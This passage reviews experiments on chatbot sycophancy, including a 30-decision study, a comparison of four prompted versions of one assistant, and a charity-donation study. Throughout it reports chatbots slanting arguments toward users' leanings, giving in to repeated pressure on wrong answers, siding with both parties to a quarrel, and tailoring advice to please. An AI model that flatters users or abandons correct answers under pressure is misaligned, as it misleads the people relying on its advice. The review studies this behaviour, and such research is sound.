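Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions, picked at random from a set of 30. The set came from earlier research by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not choose tasks that would make sycophancy look harmful or harmless. The decisions included splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, sharing $3 with a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and saying how much the government should spend to cure a disease. Most of the decisions could affect participants' pay.

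Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then made about a third of their final choices alone and the rest after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. Half of these conversations were with an ordinary chatbot and half with a more flattering one, which had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

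Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version.

People who leaned opposite ways ended up closer together after using the ordinary chatbot, whereas they would have ended up further apart if this slant had pushed them further in the direction they already favoured. The two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart when people decided alone and 0.81 apart after the ordinary chatbot. After the more flattering chatbot they were 1.00 apart, which is not distinguishable from the gap with no chatbot.

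The ordinary chatbot's estimated effect was towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten of these effects were even marginally significant. The one marginally significant effect in the other direction was on how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

In one conversation, a participant was leaning towards putting little into a group fund. The ordinary chatbot calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the participant, which supported giving little, but it also suggested contributing 40% to 50% as a compromise. The participant contributed $1.61 out of $3.

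Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot worked mainly by giving people information. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments, stated more facts or, on questions with a right answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. They did not converge more in longer conversations. The share of supporting arguments also predicted the effect on choices better than the amount of flattering language did, much as one-sided facts mattered more than validation in the political experiments. But these are correlations, and the chatbot's replies depended partly on what users wrote.

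Convergence is not always an improvement. A cautious saver and a bold investor may both know what suits them, and a chatbot that moves both towards the middle may help neither. Confusion can also look like convergence, because someone at the end of a scale can only err towards the middle.

Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign of this in most tasks, but some in the three where people chose between two options. When they replaced those choices with people's stated certainty about which option was right, the overall convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations (both figures adjust for differences between tasks and participants). So a good part of the overall effect depends on those three tasks, but the rest is still clearly different from zero.

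### More accurate and more confident, but better calibrated?

Seven of the tasks, such as the tax bill, had a right answer. The table shows each chatbot's effects compared with deciding alone, in standard deviations.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people leaning opposite ways | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between their beliefs about which side is right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
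| Size of errors on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty on those tasks | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty on the other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The ordinary chatbot made people both more accurate and more certain, so their calibration could have improved, stayed the same or got worse. If people had been 60% sure and right 40% of the time, and a chatbot made them 65% sure and right 45% of the time, they would be exactly as overconfident as before. The two effects in the table don't show which happened, because one is in standard deviations of error and the other is in standard deviations of certainty, which are different units.

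The experiment collected the data needed to test calibration. Participants said how certain they were that the best answer lay within a small range around their own, and on seven tasks the researchers knew whether it did. They could have used these data to make a reliability table for each group, but they reported accuracy and certainty separately.

The more flattering chatbot may have harmed calibration, because it raised participants' certainty at least as much as the ordinary one did but may not have made them more accurate. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, its reduction in errors shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, which could be due to chance, while the ordinary chatbot's stays at 0.12. However, the evidence that the two chatbots differed in their effect on accuracy is weak.

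The second row of the table shows a more worrying result. Participants also said how sure they were that the right choice lay on one side of a threshold, such as sending the stranger more than $1.50. After using the more flattering chatbot, people who had leaned opposite ways made much the same choices as they would have made alone, but became surer that their own side was right.

### Users who expect flattery

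Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model in which users expect flattery and discount it, to explain why a slanted adviser might still bring people together.

Suppose two users start with estimates a distance G apart. The chatbot has an honest estimate of its own, but shifts it by an amount β towards whichever side the user favours. Each user expects a shift of b, subtracts it, and then averages the result with their own estimate, giving the chatbot a weight of w. The distance between the two users changes by

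w × [2(β − b) − G].

The first part in the brackets is the flattery that users failed to subtract. The second is the convergence caused by both users hearing the same honest estimate beneath the flattery. If users expect the right amount of flattery, β equals b and the first part disappears. Their choices then converge by wG, however sycophantic the chatbot is.

For example, one user wants to invest $40 of $100 in shares and another wants to invest $60, a gap of $20. The chatbot's honest estimate is $50, and both users give its advice a weight of one fifth, about what the experiment implies.

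| Chatbot's shift towards each user | What it tells them | Final gap if users expect a $10 shift | Final gap if users expect none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 and $50 | $12 | $16 |
| $10 | $40 and $60 | $16 | $20 |
| $20 | $30 and $70 | $20 | $24 |

Users who expect a $10 shift reproduce the experiment's pattern. A chatbot with the usual slant closes a fifth of the gap, and one with twice the usual slant leaves it unchanged. The model also implies, oddly, that users accustomed to flattery treat a suddenly honest chatbot as if it were criticising them, and overcorrect (first row).

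People who used AI at least weekly converged more (by 0.26 standard deviations) than those who used it less (0.10), which fits the model. The frequent users may have learned how much flattery to expect, though nobody asked participants about this. But they also found the chatbots more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight for that reason.

Convergence alone is also weak evidence that users discount flattery. In the same model, users who expect no flattery still move closer together if the chatbot's shift is less than half the distance between them. With a shift of $5, the gap in the example would fall from $20 to $18. The ordinary chatbot may have been informative enough to help even people who didn't discount its advice.

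Other research casts doubt on whether people properly discount flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that people notice some kinds of flattery more than others. They rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.2 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones on uncritical agreement, but only 0.5 higher on excitement. People also won't correct for flattery unless they see it as bias, and in the political experiments they saw the validating chatbots as unbiased. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers about their quarrels as approval, whereas users who expected flattery should have taken them as criticism.

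### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices apart. Only 10% expected convergence as large as even the more cautious estimate from the experiment, 0.13. Senior and junior researchers made similar predictions, as did economists and computer scientists.

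The survey may have contributed to this mistake, since the experts answered questions about sycophancy just before questions about choices. An expert with flattery in mind could easily forget that the chatbot would also do arithmetic and point out risks. Still, the result was not obvious in advance, so the experts can't dismiss these tasks as ones where everyone knew sycophancy would be harmless.

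### Is the chatbot typical?

The result would matter less if the experiment's ordinary chatbot were unusually frank, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages for every task and leaning to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the more flattering one. Sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024.

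This comparison covers only each model's first reply on these 30 topics. A model that gives balanced answers about stock funds may give less balanced ones about a user's sister. The models also received the experiment's own instructions and had no memory of past conversations, which some commercial chatbots keep. Memory could matter because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving a model a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement.

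### Four versions of one assistant

Whether companies will make chatbots more flattering depends partly on whether users want it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their hidden instructions. The default had no special instructions. The accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change. A mildly sycophantic version led with agreement and raised concerns gently, and a strongly sycophantic one never told users they were wrong.

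Naveed and Fain first tested the four versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a question about a common misconception. In another, each version judged the same quarrel from both sides. The last column comes from a later study with real users.

| Version | Score on a general knowledge test | Right after pressure | Cleared both sides of a quarrel | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence |
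|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53% | 81.9% | 19% | 13.9% |
| Default | 54% | 59.6% | 25% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 41% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 63% | 9.7% |

All four versions did about equally well on ordinary questions, so the instructions changed how easily the assistant gave in rather than its underlying knowledge. The strongly sycophantic version's 8.7% is unsurprising, since it was instructed to back down. The gap between the first two rows is more useful to a developer, because it suggests that a paragraph of instructions can prevent many of the default version's errors under pressure.

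In the first study with real users, 200 Americans each talked to one version of the assistant about stronger social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The accuracy-first version scored lower than the default by 0.78 points out of 5 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, after adjustment for differences such as users' initial opinions. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction. Users least liked the version that best defended correct answers, a mismatch Naveed and Fain call the *accuracy-approval gap*.

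People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. They lost confidence more often after talking to the accuracy-first version than after talking to the default, but the overall difference among the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Losses of confidence also didn't become steadily rarer as flattery increased. These policies have no correct answer to compare with people's confidence, so the study can't show whether losing confidence improved anyone's calibration.

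In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. People with the accuracy-first version added 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. But the final emails were about equally good, according to an automatic grader that scored them from 0 to 5. Adjusted for the quality of the first drafts, the average scores for the four versions were within 0.05 points of each other, with margins of error of about 0.15.

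Frank feedback might matter more on a harder task, because most people can write a complaint about headphones without expert criticism, and nearly two thirds of these writers described their English as advanced.

### Was it the accuracy that users disliked?

The accuracy-approval gap doesn't mean that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions with a simulated user and approval in policy discussions with real users. Nobody rated an assistant after learning whether it had been right or had given in to the user. When Sah and colleagues let people see whether advisers had been right, accuracy affected the ratings far more than confidence did.

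The instructions changed tone as well as agreement. The accuracy-first version was told to correct users directly and skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic versions were told to be warm. Users may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed more than the disagreement itself. Its instructions also suggested the phrase "I am not certain, but...", and Gaertig and Simmons found that people think less of advisers who say they are "not sure".

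Tone is probably not the whole explanation, though. Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots that had the same instructions about tone, and most people chose the flattering one.

### How much flattery users want

The evidence on whether users want flattery appears to conflict. Users preferred it in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, but users in the 30-decision experiment slightly preferred less of it. They rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, on scales from 1 to 5, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

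The two experiments used different baselines. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one designed to be impartial and one designed to challenge users, both probably less agreeable than the chatbots people normally use. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which already flattered people, with one that flattered them more. Naveed and Fain made both kinds of comparison. The default version raised approval relative to the accuracy-first version, but the sycophantic versions did not detectably raise it further.

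These findings would make sense if approval rises with flattery up to roughly the level of today's default chatbots, then levels off or falls slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level users like. If so, companies have little reason to make their chatbots more flattering, but a company that made its chatbot franker might lose approval.

The evidence that users' preference for flattery levels off is still thin. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in the discussion study, so they could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. The losses in the 30-decision experiment are tiny, and smaller than the effect of the underlying model. People were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o. OpenAI's April 2025 update is also a counterexample, because trial users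 seemed to like it although it was more flattering than the version it replaced. But the update changed other things too, so flattery may not have been what they liked.

A better test would vary the AI's agreement in small steps, keep its tone the same, and let people choose again after learning which advice was right.

### Giving money to charity

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with human advisers in a decision about real money. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

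The chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This comparison is fairer than one with Reddit replies because both kinds of adviser had similar instructions and a live conversation. Human advisers openly challenged the plan only 3% of the time, which also shows that people are gentle with strangers in private.

Participants rated the chatbot about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers on trustworthiness and advice quality. They also noticed that it was more sycophantic. But the more sycophantic they found an adviser, human or chatbot, the less manipulative they thought it was. This fits poorly with the theory that users discount flattery, although someone can like an adviser and still allow for its bias.

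Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out important ones, such as the chatbot reducing donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. Flattery might also have polarised donations without changing the average, by making generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish.

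When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to, so asking a model for its opinion in isolation may reveal little about the advice it gives in conversation.

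### Why other experiments found harm

The experiments differ in what people were deciding and in what the flattering chatbot was compared with.

| Experiment | What people were deciding | Comparison with the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 mostly economic choices | An ordinary chatbot, and no chatbot |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Who was right in their own quarrel | A chatbot told to disapprove |
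| Rathje and colleagues | Their political opinions | Chatbots that disagreed, had no special instructions or talked about pets |
| Batista and Griffiths | A hidden rule about numbers | Chatbots that chose examples in other ways |
| Bo and colleagues | How to repair a program | A chatbot that tended to correct mistakes |

The choice of comparison may explain much of the conflict. In the 30-decision experiment, people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more flattering chatbot than with the ordinary one. If Conlon and Schwardmann had tested only those two chatbots, they could have reported that sycophancy drives people apart. But comparison with a group that had no chatbot showed that the ordinary chatbot had brought people together and that extra flattery had cancelled the benefit. Like the others, their experiment shows that more flattery is worse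 than less, but it doesn't show that flattering advice is worse than no advice.

The results also depend on how the chatbot is prompted. Cheng et al. and Rathje et al. found their main effects with chatbots explicitly told to take the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann tested their own chatbot of this kind, and it did no better than no advice.

The number puzzle fits this pattern less well, because the default chatbot did as badly there as one told to confirm people's guesses. The difference may lie in the task. People looking for the hidden rule depended on the chatbot for new evidence, and it chose examples that fitted their guess, whereas people estimating a tax bill already had all the facts and the chatbot could help by doing the sum.

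In quarrels, the chatbot usually has to rely on the user's account. In the 30-decision experiment, people began with a prewritten message that described the problem neutrally and stated their leaning, and only 14% edited it. But someone who complains about her sister writes the whole message herself and may leave out the sister's best argument, which would leave even a balanced chatbot with less information. People may also care more about being right in a family quarrel than about the price of coffee, which could make them less willing to hear the other side.

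The type of task made no significant difference within the 30-decision experiment. But the estimated convergence was smaller for moral tasks (0.07) than for the others (0.16), and the result for moral tasks alone could have been due to chance. The moral tasks also involved decisions such as sharing $3 with a stranger, which are very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister. To find out whether an ordinary chatbot makes real quarrels worse, researchers would need to let people describe their quarrels in their own words, randomly assign some people to have no chatbot, and later ask both sides whether they had made up.
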